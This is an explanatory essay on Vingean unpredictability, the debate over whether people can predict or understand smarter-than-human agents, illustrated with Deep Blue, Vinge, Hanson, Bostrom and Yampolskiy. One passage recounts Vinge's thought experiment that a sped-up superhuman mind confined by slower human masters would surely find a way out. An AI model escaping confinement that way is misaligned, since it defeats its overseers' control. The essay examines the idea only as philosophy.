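# Vingean Unpredictability and the Comprehensibility of Smarter Agents

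## Predicting an agent and understanding it

Vingean unpredictability is the idea that nobody can predict exactly what an agent smarter than they are will do. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who held that people could neither predict nor understand a world shaped by minds greater than their own. AI safety researchers have kept part of that idea. Others, including the physicist David Deutsch, think Vinge was wrong about what people can understand. The argument is mostly about machines that don't exist yet, but most of the disputed points also apply to an ordinary game of chess.

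A beginner playing chess against a much stronger program may sometimes guess its next move, but if she could do so every time, she would play as well as the program does. This point is known as Vinge's Principle. She still expects to lose, and she does. She hears why the decisive move worked only after the game, when a friend who plays well explains it. The program had given up a bishop for no reason she could see, and taking it drew her king into the open, which led to checkmate six moves later. She may understand the explanation, or she may nod and take the same bishop again next week.

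Her evening raises four questions, and they can have different answers:

1. Can we foresee the exact act?
2. Can we foresee the result?
3. Can we understand the act afterwards, with teaching?
4. Can we do so in the time available?

For the beginner the answers are no, yes, perhaps, and no.

To understand the bishop move is to grasp why it wins well enough to use the idea. A nod is weak evidence that she understands, so a good teacher would set up a new position where the same idea works and see whether she finds it. She doesn't have to work the idea out unaided, and what she can't follow tonight she may follow easily after two years of lessons. "She can't understand it" could therefore mean that she can't understand it tonight, or that she never will, which is a much stronger claim.

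### What "smarter" means

In this debate, a smarter agent is one that finds better ways to achieve its goals than we can. The definition leaves out wisdom, consciousness and whether the goals are any good. A weaker party can also use it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what a poor chess player could mean by calling Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, a better player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". If the poor player tries to guess either man's next move, he can only pick whatever looks best to him, so his guess is the same for both. But he expects Kasparov to win the game, and a draw or a loss would count against his belief that Kasparov is better. He can therefore test that belief even though he couldn't judge a single move on its merits.

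An agent can be smarter than an observer in just one domain. The same essay describes a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns, but he is very confident that they will arrive. The friend doesn't have to be more intelligent overall, as long as he knows the streets and wants the visitor to catch his flight. The domain also has to leave some room for improvement. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can be smarter than her at that game.

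### Deep Blue

The standard example of a machine smarter than people at one thing is Deep Blue, a chess computer that IBM built in the 1990s. Kasparov, then world champion, beat it 4–2 in February 1996 but lost the rematch 3.5–2.5 in May 1997. According to *Deep Blue*, IBM's own history of the machine, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

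Deep Blue worked mainly by search. It examined its possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on, scored the positions at the end of each sequence, and chose the move that led to the best score its opponent couldn't prevent. Murray Campbell, who helped build it, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017) that the 1997 version examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. It looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead (one White, one Black), and sometimes 20 or more.

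Deep Blue could do nothing outside chess. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, their report on the match for other computer-chess people, mention that two American talk-show hosts joked that it couldn't jump over a fence or have a date. Schaeffer and Plaat thought its superiority was unproven even within chess. In their opinion, Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances, and a player with another style, such as Anatoly Karpov, might have given the machine trouble.

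Hardly anyone predicted that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov. Most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. Campbell, who knew the machine far better than they did, thought a drawn match was most likely, and he still expected one when the last game began. By contrast, the beginner can confidently predict that she will lose because she knows the gap in skill is enormous. When two players are close in skill, or when nobody has a good measure of one of them, knowing that both want to win doesn't help much in predicting the winner.

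People still argue about the second game. Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, but it played a quiet bishop move, Be4, and went on to beat Kasparov. Kasparov was sure he knew how computers played, and the move didn't fit. After the third game he went as far as suggesting that human players might have been making moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat found the move impressive but not mysterious. Deep Blue had spent about fifteen minutes on it, compared with the normal three. It had first preferred the queen move, but that move's score fell as the search went deeper, because Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material. The bishop move kept Deep Blue's gains without allowing him that play, and all of this lay within the depth that the machine could search.

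Kasparov could see what was good about the move. Later that month he wrote in *Time* magazine that the machine had passed up a short-term advantage and had shown "a very human sense of danger". But he was baffled by how a computer had come to play such a move. A person can easily understand why an act works without understanding how the agent arrived at it.

He also lacked evidence. He had asked IBM for printouts of the machine's calculations, but at the time of the *Time* article he still didn't have the complete set. Someone who could follow a decision with the records in front of him may fail to make sense of it without them, and that failure isn't caused by a limit of the human mind.

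Then there is the way the game ended. Kasparov resigned. Chess players on the internet soon worked out that the final position was a draw, since he could have gone on checking Deep Blue's king for ever. His team broke this to him over lunch the next day, after a glass of wine, and he thought for five minutes and agreed. So the idea was well within his powers. He needed it at the board, though, where it was worth half a point in a match that he lost by one. (The machine had missed the draw too, which lay slightly beyond the depth of its search.)

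### Running a program by hand

An objection that a reader left under Arbital's entry *Vinge's Principle* also concerns time. Arbital is an online reference work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The reader suggests that because Deep Blue is a program, a person could carry out all its calculations on paper and so predict its exact moves. The reader also doubts that such a machine is really better than us at chess, and thinks it may only be faster.

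The objection rests on computational universality, the fact that one machine, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any computer can run. The machine only has to read a symbol, write or erase one, and look up what to do next in a list of instructions. A patient person with a pencil, an eraser and an endless supply of paper can do these things too, so she can also run any program.

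In 1948 Alan Turing and his colleague David Champernowne devised a chess program that was too complex for the computers of the day. In 1952 Turing used it to play a game against the computer scientist Alick Glennie, doing its calculations by hand. A single move took him up to half an hour. The program lost in 29 moves.

So the reader is right about what is possible in principle, but the calculation is far too long to do by hand. At 200 million positions a second and three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions before moving. A person who spent one minute on each, and never slept, would need about 68,000 years to predict the next move. The same entry allows for this by saying that the programmers give up the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". A person who did finish the calculation would have a move exactly as good as Deep Blue's. She would be playing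 at its level, though very slowly, as Vinge's Principle requires of anyone who can predict its moves.

She might still not know why the move was good. For example, suppose a child starts with 49 and subtracts 1, then 3, then 5, and so on through the odd numbers until she reaches 0, counting the subtractions as she goes. The remainders are 48, 45, 40, 33, 24, 13 and 0, so the count is seven, which is the square root of 49. She only needs to know how to subtract to get this answer, and she may never have heard of square roots.

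To understand the procedure she has to see why it works. If she lays out dots in a square, one dot to start with, then each larger square needs an L-shaped border of new dots: 3 of them, then 5, then 7. The first *n* odd numbers therefore always add up to *n* × *n*, or

1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2*n* − 1) = *n*².

Once she has seen that, she can say, without doing the subtractions, that 10,000 will take a hundred of them. She can also say that 50 will go wrong, because after seven subtractions 1 is left over and the next number to subtract is 15. She could have followed the instructions perfectly for years without learning either of these things, so being able to run a program is not the same as understanding it. The claim that a being able to run any program can also come to understand anything needs a separate argument.

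When enthusiasts rebuilt Turing's chess program for a conference in 2012, they couldn't get it to reproduce the recorded game because Turing hadn't worked out the score of every move. He had opened by pushing the king's pawn two squares, presumably because that looked obviously better than one, but the program's rules gave the one-square push the higher score. Turing had helped write the rules and still got their first move wrong, even though he estimated that the program played about as well as he did. Failing to predict something is therefore poor evidence that it's smarter than you, because you will also fail to predict the result of any calculation too tedious to carry out.

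### Two senses of "unknowable"

There are three competing views on how well humans can predict or understand smarter agents. Vinge held that the world will pass beyond our understanding once greater-than-human intelligence appears, a point he called the Singularity. He compared our position to that of a goldfish among people. Many writers on AI alignment hold that we can't predict a smarter agent's moves but can often predict what those moves will achieve. Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood.

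People on different sides have used the word "unknowable" to mean two different things. An agent is unpredictable when we can't say in advance what it will do. It is unintelligible when we can't understand what it did, even afterwards and with an explanation. Most good jokes are unpredictable but intelligible, since the listener couldn't have supplied the punchline but gets it at once. An agent's behavior can also be predictable but unintelligible. Many chess programs play their first moves from a stored book of openings. If a program's book has only one reply to a beginner's usual opening, she will soon be able to predict that reply perfectly, and can still have no idea what it's for.

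Much of the disagreement depends on whether a writer means prediction or understanding. If Vinge's claim is only that we couldn't predict greater minds, Deutsch needn't deny it, since he can hold that people can understand what is explained to them without holding that they can guess what a cleverer mind will think of. If the claim is that greater minds would be unintelligible to us, either Vinge or Deutsch is wrong. The two claims also require different evidence. A grandmaster's failure to guess a program's move is evidence only that the move was unpredictable. To show that it was unintelligible, he would have to keep failing to understand it even with the machine's records, a good teacher and as much time as he liked.

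That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose Deutsch is right that some chain of explanation leads from what people know now to anything a superhuman mind might do. If the chain takes a century to follow and the decision is due on Friday, the people who have to decide are in no better position than Kasparov was when he resigned.

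## Vinge's claim that a world with superhuman minds would be unintelligible to us

Vinge first ran into the problem as a fiction writer. In March 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain. The natural sequel was about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge sent something of the kind to *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, who returned it with a letter saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write this story. In a comment in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge recalled that he had simply extrapolated the technology and fallen into an abyss.

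The chimpanzee was easier to write about because a computer in its head might make it only about as clever as a person. An amplified human would be cleverer than any author. Vinge's Principle applies to fiction here, because if he has to escape from a laboratory by a plan that no ordinary human would think of, the author has to think of that plan.

In *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence Can We Describe It in Fiction*, Harris (2025) finds Campbell's rejection puzzling, because Campbell had already published A. E. van Vogt's *Slan* and many other stories about superhuman intelligence. Authors can fake a good deal of such intelligence. A detective writer starts from the solution and works backwards to the clues, and she may spend a month on a deduction that her detective makes in ten seconds. This gives readers a convincing picture of a mind faster than hers, but it can't give them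 an idea that no human could have had.

Vinge's own solution was to keep superhuman minds away from the story. In 2003 he told interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that an author can use a huge disaster to set technology back to a level that readers can follow. In his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, he made superhuman intelligence physically impossible in parts of the galaxy so that characters with human-level minds could have adventures there.

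Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, wrote that hard science-fiction writers increasingly "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. He based his explanation on the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even better one. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and wrote that we would have to discard our old models once it did.

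The difficulty writers have in imagining the future is evidence about how well we can predict superhuman minds, but not about whether we could understand their explanations, because no such mind had yet explained anything to anybody. Campbell's letter gives us no reason to think we couldn't follow the sequel if the amplified human wrote it himself, as plainly as he could, for ordinary readers. Vinge needed a different argument to support his view that we couldn't.

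### Mark Twain and the goldfish

He had made this stronger claim in public in 1982, on a panel at the annual conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2012 interview in Lightspeed, he recalled telling the audience that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". Earlier inventions also had consequences that nobody expected, but people could understand them when they came. Vinge said that if a time machine brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, we could explain our world to him in a day or two, but that we could never explain it to a goldfish.

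Twain died in 1910 and could hardly have predicted the internet, but Vinge's example is about whether Twain could understand it once someone explained it to him. Vinge himself therefore separated predicting from understanding. Ordinary progress makes the future unpredictable, and he thought superhuman minds would also make it unintelligible.

Vinge thought the word "singularity" occurred to him while he was talking on that panel. He had black holes in mind, because only a few kinds of information can be obtained from one. He repeated the comparison in a column for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, writing that the world would pass far beyond our understanding. In the same column he complained, as a writer, that nobody could now set a realistic story among the stars. In the mid-1990s he told Kevin Kelly in the *Wired* interview *Singular Visionary* that things would be "completely unknowable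 beyond that point". Readers who don't know his goldfish comparison could easily take that as a remark about forecasting.

Vinge's goldfish comparison shows that some minds can't follow some explanations, which nobody denies. It supports his claim only if superhuman minds would stand to us as we stand to goldfish, and that is the point in dispute. We might instead be like Twain, whose knowledge was out of date but who could have understood the modern world after a long explanation.

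The goldfish is also an odd choice of animal, because it can't understand an explanation of anything, whether the stock market or its own bowl. People can understand explanations even of things that played no part in their ancestors' lives, such as black holes. So there is a line between creatures that can understand explanations and creatures that can't, and humans are above it. Vinge's claim requires a second line above humans, which may exist, but the goldfish comparison isn't evidence for it.

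The Twain example also makes our own world look easier to understand than it is. In a day or two he could learn to use a phone and find out that it sends voices and pictures by radio. He wouldn't learn how its processor works, but most phone owners don't know that either. If that counts as understanding our world, the standard is fairly low, and we might meet it in a superhuman world by finding out what the machines do and roughly what their owners want. If understanding requires more, Twain could presumably still achieve it, but he would need several years at an engineering college rather than a few days.

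### A dog's mind at high speed

The 1993 paper contains Vinge's best attempt to describe what superhuman minds might be like. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge called this kind of sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity".

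"Strong superhumanity" would be something better in kind. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he expected that a dog's mind run at very high speed would not produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought many people who speculated about superintelligence were picturing only a sped-up human mind, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind.

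A weakly superhuman mind could get far ahead of us and still be intelligible. Each of the prisoner's thoughts is an ordinary human thought, and he could explain any one of them to his masters. But by the time they had taken in the first sentence, he would have had months of further thoughts. Like the chess beginner, they could understand with teaching, but not in the time available. Vinge's claim about the goldfish therefore requires a strongly superhuman mind, not just a faster one.

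The dog example does show that speed can't replace every other ability, since a faster dog still wouldn't do geometry. But dogs have had the last thousand years too, and as far as anyone knows they discovered nothing in that time. Over the same period, humans wrote things down, found mistakes in them and built on what was left. More time is very useful, but only to a mind that can accumulate explanations. To apply the argument to people, Vinge would have to show that our kind of accumulation also stops somewhere.

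The argument also concerns what a mind can discover by itself, whereas the Twain case concerns what someone else can explain to it. The beginner might never have found the bishop sacrifice in a lifetime of play, but she could still learn it from a friend in an evening. A dog can't learn geometry even from a teacher, but that doesn't follow from its inability to discover geometry, and whether people have a similar limit has to be checked separately.

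Vinge did think that human minds have a ceiling. Vinge wrote that a mind which never grew couldn't live for ever, because within a few millennia it would be going round and round like a loop of tape. He told Lightspeed that the human mind can only handle so much complexity. Nobody has lived long enough to test this, and his illustration was a short story by Larry Niven. Even if he's right, running out of new things to think is different from being unable to follow a new thing when someone else brings it. An uncle who tells the same six stories every Christmas may still enjoy hearing a seventh. (Whether intelligence comes in different kinds at all, or only in different amounts, is a further dispute.)

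### People who grow with it

Vinge made one large exception to his claim. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from machines, but also from people who improved their own minds by connecting themselves closely to computers, which he called intelligence amplification. He told Lightspeed that the world that followed would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me", but the amplified people would understand it. A friend of his in robotics accepted all of his predictions except unintelligibility, which the friend said wouldn't apply to anyone who was "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as he himself intended to do.

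This makes the new world unintelligible only to a mind that stays as it is, and it's hard to say what counts as a change. In 1993 Vinge counted any improvement in people's access to information as an increase over natural intelligence, and he thought that someone with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. By that measure, people have been increasing their intelligence since they learned to write. If notebooks, computers and better schools are enough to keep up, we can understand the new world with effort.

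Vinge thought it would take much more than that, and that whoever came out at the other end wouldn't be us. He asked Kelly to think of a person's essence as a thimble of indigo dye. The dye turns a bathtub of water quite blue, and you can still see some color if you pour the bath into a swimming pool, but eventually you are pouring the thimble into the Atlantic. He also liked to compare a vastly enlarged mind with the zygote, the single fertilized cell a person grows from. He was sure he understood his zygote as well as it had ever understood itself, and he bet it didn't understand him.

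As an analogy, a zygote has the same defect as a goldfish, because it never understood anything. Vinge mentioned a more useful case in the same interview with Lightspeed. Most of us, he said, would agree that we are pretty much the same person we were at five. A five-year-old can't follow a proof in calculus, and no teacher could get her through one in a few days, but she may find it easy at eighteen. It would be a bad mistake to conclude from her inability at five that she could never understand calculus. Vinge's claim that a world with superhuman minds would be unintelligible to us is as strong as he wanted only if the growth we'd need to understand it is more like the zygote's than the child's.

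### The 1998 discussion

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get Vinge's idea properly examined. He explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Good, Drexler and Minsky were among those who didn't. Vinge replied to the comments, and then for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list, a forum about the future of technology.

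The criticism surprised Vinge because people he talked to usually doubted that a machine could ever match a human mind. These commenters mostly accepted that one could, but objected to his claim that greater minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three claims that people had combined under the term "Singularity": that progress would become extremely fast, that superintelligence would arrive, and that nobody could predict what came afterwards. He wasn't at all sure of the third, even if the other two were true, and he thought it unfortunate that some people had made it part of the definition. He called it a very strong claim that tended to create a mental block. If we could know nothing about the world after the Singularity, he argued, we'd have no reason to try to make it go well, because we couldn't anticipate what any present action would lead to.

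Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, he expected economic reasoning to explain part of their behavior. Above all, he expected a superintelligence to keep the basic values its makers gave it, deliberately or by mistake, and to have the power to shape the world to fit them. One that cared only about park benches would fill the universe with them. So anyone who knew a superintelligence's values could roughly predict what the world would become.

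He admitted that it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter best serves a given value, and that we might be unable to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. In that last respect, he said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still predict many aspects of what they did. This is a good answer to the opaque wall if we can find out the values. It is a much weaker answer to the goldfish comparison, because we might foresee every one of those park benches without understanding any step in how the superintelligence made them.

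In his own comment, Hanson rejected the goldfish comparison. He denied that minds form a ranking in which each creature is baffled by anything a few levels above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract understanding, whereas humans have general language and can reason about minds in general, including minds that don't exist yet. Understanding some future minds might take concepts that we lack, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. One person can only handle so much complexity, but groups already understand things that no member does. Instead of Vinge's wall, Hanson saw the future fading into "a fog of possibilities, as usual".

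Hanson was right that the goldfish falls short of an important line, but he concluded too quickly that we can understand everything beyond it. He argued that even some really stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if we explained it in enough detail. But a program may follow detailed instructions without knowing why they work, as the child did when she subtracted her odd numbers, and Hanson's argument requires the program to know why.

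Damien Sullivan, another commenter, made a similar but bolder claim. He proposed that all undamaged human beings and all other sentient beings can comprehend the same things. Greater minds might be faster and hold more at once, as a new computer does compared with an old one, but he saw no reason to believe in minds that differed from ours as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He added that he might never find out if he was wrong, which is a fair point because no human could explain an example of an idea that no human can grasp.

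Max More, a philosopher who wrote about human enhancement, accepted the argument about the dog and used it against Vinge. If speed alone doesn't make a mind better in kind, then a very fast human-level machine needn't quickly become strongly superhuman. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists haven't yet managed to raise it. A superintelligence would also need money, experiments and other people's cooperation, all of which take time. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, people would have longer to follow events, though the extra time wouldn't help anyone who was really in the goldfish's position.

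On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney (1998) discussed the popular comparison between people and insects. Since insects may have no understanding at all, he asked whether they can predict us in as much detail as they need. They often can. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal and keeps away, which is sensible because some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived by living near us. Finney concluded that we might be like ants to superhuman minds and still predict some of what they do.

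That seems right, but it isn't very comforting. A rule like "keep away from large animals" works for an insect as long as people aren't thinking about insects. When people are, they put out poisoned bait, and ants carry it home because it looks to them like any other food. Insects also evolved their rules as the ones with worse rules died, over more generations than we would have.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this the mild form of the claim and thought it still very credible. He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly, but his intuition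 still favored the strong form.

He had also come to take seriously a more modest picture of superhuman minds. Most human thought is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman might be built the same way, with an enormous amount of hidden processing and a conscious part, not much deeper than a person, that makes decisions from the results. It would look to us like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. We could talk to it and follow its reasons as far as it knew them, but it might not know where its best thoughts came from any more than we do with our own.

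Vinge also made predictions, though he admitted that he had no business doing so. One was that after the Singularity, any goal that a human could state and objectively measure success at might be attainable. The physicist Michael Nielsen had given counterexamples that physics or mathematics rules out for any mind, such as sending signals faster than light, and Vinge thought some of them were good. Even with those exceptions, Vinge was predicting results without explaining how they would be achieved, and writers on AI alignment later kept this part of his idea.

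Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied. He wrote that Vinge evidently didn't mean "unknowable" literally but for some reason still liked the word, and that the remaining disagreement was about speed. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine in a billion years, while Vinge thought this was likely within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Nine days later, in a post to the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson gave up, complaining that all Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" was that big changes would come when we got superhumans.

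That understates Vinge's claim. When others on the list suggested "horizon" as a better word, because a horizon recedes as you approach it, Vinge agreed that it would suit someone who was becoming more than human, but he kept "singularity" for the rest of us. "Horizon" reminded him of past technological changes, which people had been flexible enough to absorb. He thought this change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, adding "or a goldfish" in brackets after the chimpanzee, with a smiley. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after the Singularity would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and he was still using the goldfish comparison in 2012.

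## Vingean uncertainty: unpredictable moves, predictable results

Eliezer Yudkowsky at first agreed with the strongest form of Vinge's claim. At 17, he announced his web page "Staring into the Singularity" in a message titled *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996). He described the page as an attempt to drive home the "utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than humans and to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile.

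Two years later he took part in Hanson's discussion of Vinge. He answered the question of what life would be like after the Singularity with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But he answered yes to whether the Singularity would be a good thing, reasoning that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. So he was sure enough of such beings' morals to leave the future to them, even though he claimed that nobody could know how they would live. He later declared everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete.

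By 2007, Yudkowsky was treating unpredictability as someone else's view. In "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the alignment research group that supports his work, he divided believers in the Singularity into three schools. One expected technology to keep accelerating along smooth curves. Another, in which he included I. J. Good and himself, expected smarter minds to build still smarter ones in a runaway process. He named the third school the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and listed Vinge as its advocate. Its core claim was that smarter minds would make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim was that you'd have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where Deep Blue would move, and that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence was therefore "absolutely unpredictable".

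Someone who can't name Deep Blue's next move may still know a good deal about how the game will end, so that "therefore" is a mistake. Yudkowsky made this point himself in two posts in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the essay with Kasparov and Mr. G, he noted that people usually predict things by picturing the present and running it forward, as astronomers do with the planets. The visitor being driven to the airport can't do that, yet he can predict his arrival without even knowing which part of the city he started from. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes the other post on the "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

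Alignment writers now call this state of mind Vingean uncertainty. As an agent gets further ahead of us, we become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their final outcome. According to Arbital, this rejects the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a short 2012 entry on the discussion site LessWrong, accepts that nobody could always predict a superintelligence without being one. But it argues that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them.

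### The argument for Vinge's Principle

If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. So if you're weaker than Deep Blue, you can't always predict its moves.

The argument assumes that anyone who knows the right move can make it. That is true in chess, because anyone can move a piece, but a tennis fan might predict exactly where a champion will serve and still be unable to hit the ball there.

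It also assumes that you worked out the prediction without a machine's help. Many chess programs can display the move they intend to play, and reading it off a screen takes no skill. A superhuman agent could likewise tell us its plans, and if it was honest, we'd know what it was going to do without being any cleverer.

The converse of the Principle doesn't hold, so a player whose moves you can't predict isn't necessarily better than you. Two equally good players can repeatedly fail to predict each other, because many positions have several good moves and the players prefer different ones.

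### Predicting some of the moves

The Principle only rules out predicting all of a strong program's moves. Even a beginner can predict some of them, such as when the program is in check and has only one legal move.

Getting every move right is very hard, because small error rates add up. Suppose a club player names the program's move correctly half the time, and treat his guesses as independent. His chance of matching it through a 40-move game is

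(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 1 in 1.1 trillion.

If he were right 90% of the time, he would match the program in about one game out of 68. At 99%, he would match it in two games out of three.

These figures are a poor guide to how well he would play, because a mismatch needn't be a blunder. He could fail to predict half of the program's moves and still be nearly as strong, if the moves he chose instead were nearly as good. Another player might match the program on 39 of 40 moves and still lose because he left his queen open to capture on the other one.

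In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, the contributors call a domain "rich" if more thinking keeps turning up better options, and the Principle applies only to rich domains. Noughts and crosses isn't one. The ten-year-old who plays it perfectly may not know which of two equally good corners a machine will choose, but that isn't because it's smarter than she is. (The contributors do point out that a real game against a person is richer, since a clever opponent might bribe or distract her.)

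Some hard problems aren't rich either. A good combination lock opens for one code in a million and gives no sign when a guess is close, so a genius with no other information would have to try the codes one by one, like anybody else.

An agent can also surprise us without being more competent than we are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an AI that searches options people find hard to think about. We might fail to predict it even if it were less competent than us overall.

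### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

To find out what the beginner knows about Deep Blue when she can't predict its moves, we can compare it with a player whose moves she predicts equally badly. This comparison requires calibration, an idea from forecasting.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. This can be easy. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

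The beginner can do the same with Deep Blue. Suppose it has 20 legal moves, as White does at the start of a game, and she gives each a 5% chance. Deep Blue will play exactly one of them, so after 100 positions like this she'll have made 2,000 forecasts of 5%, and 100 of them (5%) will have come true. She is perfectly calibrated, although she knows only how the pieces move.

A hypothetical machine called RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the beginner would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position. If she gives 20 moves a 5% chance each, RandomBlue rolls a 20-sided die. Her forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both machines on every turn. But she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue will soon put its queen where she can take it.

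She should also react differently when each machine makes a move that looks bad to her. Deep Blue compares its options and plays the one that scores best, so if it plays a move she thought was poor, it has probably found something that she missed. When RandomBlue plays the same move, the die has probably just landed on a bad one, and her chances have improved. (In 2016 several commentators briefly took a move by the Go program AlphaGo, its 37th in the second game against Lee Sedol, for a mistake.)

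Her trust in Deep Blue should depend on how sure she is that it's working properly. Suppose she is 99% sure, and that a working machine makes an apparent blunder on 2% of its moves and a broken one on 50%. After one apparent blunder, she should still be about 80% sure that it's working. After two in a row, she should be only 14% sure.

### Why the beginner can't add it all up

The beginner's beliefs about the two machines seem to contradict each other. She gives both machines the same odds for every move, and the moves decide the game, yet she gives the machines different odds of winning.

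A perfect reasoner couldn't. Taking the beginner's own replies as settled, such a reasoner could multiply the odds of the individual moves to get the odds of each complete game *g*, and then add up the games that the machine wins:

P(machine wins) = sum of P(*g*) over every game *g* that the machine wins.

Since the odds for every move are the same for both machines, the totals would be the same too. But if the machine has 20 choices on each of 40 moves, it can choose in 20⁴⁰ ways, or about 10⁵², which is too many for anyone to add up. The beginner instead forecasts the result from her knowledge that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and is good at it.

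If she could do the calculation, she wouldn't have given every move 5%. She would see which moves lose, expect Deep Blue to avoid them, and make different forecasts for the two machines from the first move on. Her combination of beliefs is possible only because she can't work out everything that follows from what she knows. Philosophers would say she isn't logically omniscient.

By contrast, the visitor on the way to the airport can't predict the turns because he has no map. A perfect reasoner without a map would be just as unsure of each turn, because the friend's turns depend on streets the reasoner can't see, and just as confident of arriving. A map would help the visitor a lot, but more facts about the game wouldn't help the beginner, who already has the rules and the position in front of her. A powerful AI may be hard to predict partly because it has information we lack.

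One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predicting a result without the steps is unimpressive, because we can't follow a pinball's path either and we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that the cases are different. If you know the odds for every bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, but knowing the odds for each of Kasparov's moves isn't enough to predict that he'll win, because you also have to know that he's trying to.

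The other objection was that any control system can produce predictable results through unpredictable moves, so this pattern doesn't show that an agent is highly intelligent. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room for months ahead, but you can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

Unpredictable steps leading to a predictable result aren't evidence of intelligence, as the objection says. But the thermostat is unpredictable only because the weather is. Someone who knew the room's temperature at every moment could predict exactly when the heating would switch on. The beginner has the same information about the position on the board as Deep Blue, and she still can't predict its move.

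### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved that superintelligence is unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

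This is the same argument as the one for Vinge's Principle, applied to every domain at once, and it has the same limits. It works if "accurately predict" means getting every decision right without help. It doesn't rule out predicting one decision, or most of them, or using another machine to do it. Yampolskiy accepts that we may be able to predict better than chance, so he and the alignment writers don't disagree about much.

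His definition is probably more useful than his proof. He distinguishes being unable to predict an AI from being unable to explain or comprehend it, so he doesn't claim to have shown that a superintelligence would be unintelligible. He also suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observer has to revise her beliefs after seeing what the agent does. As a rule of thumb, he expects the surprise to grow in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That seems doubtful, because a superintelligence playing noughts and crosses wouldn't surprise a ten-year-old much, and a beginner's blunders can astonish a grandmaster.

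Yampolskiy's proof doesn't support his conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". A programmer who can't predict any of a chess program's moves may still be certain that it will never move a rook diagonally, because it only chooses from a list of legal moves. She can know something about all its possible moves without knowing which one it will make.

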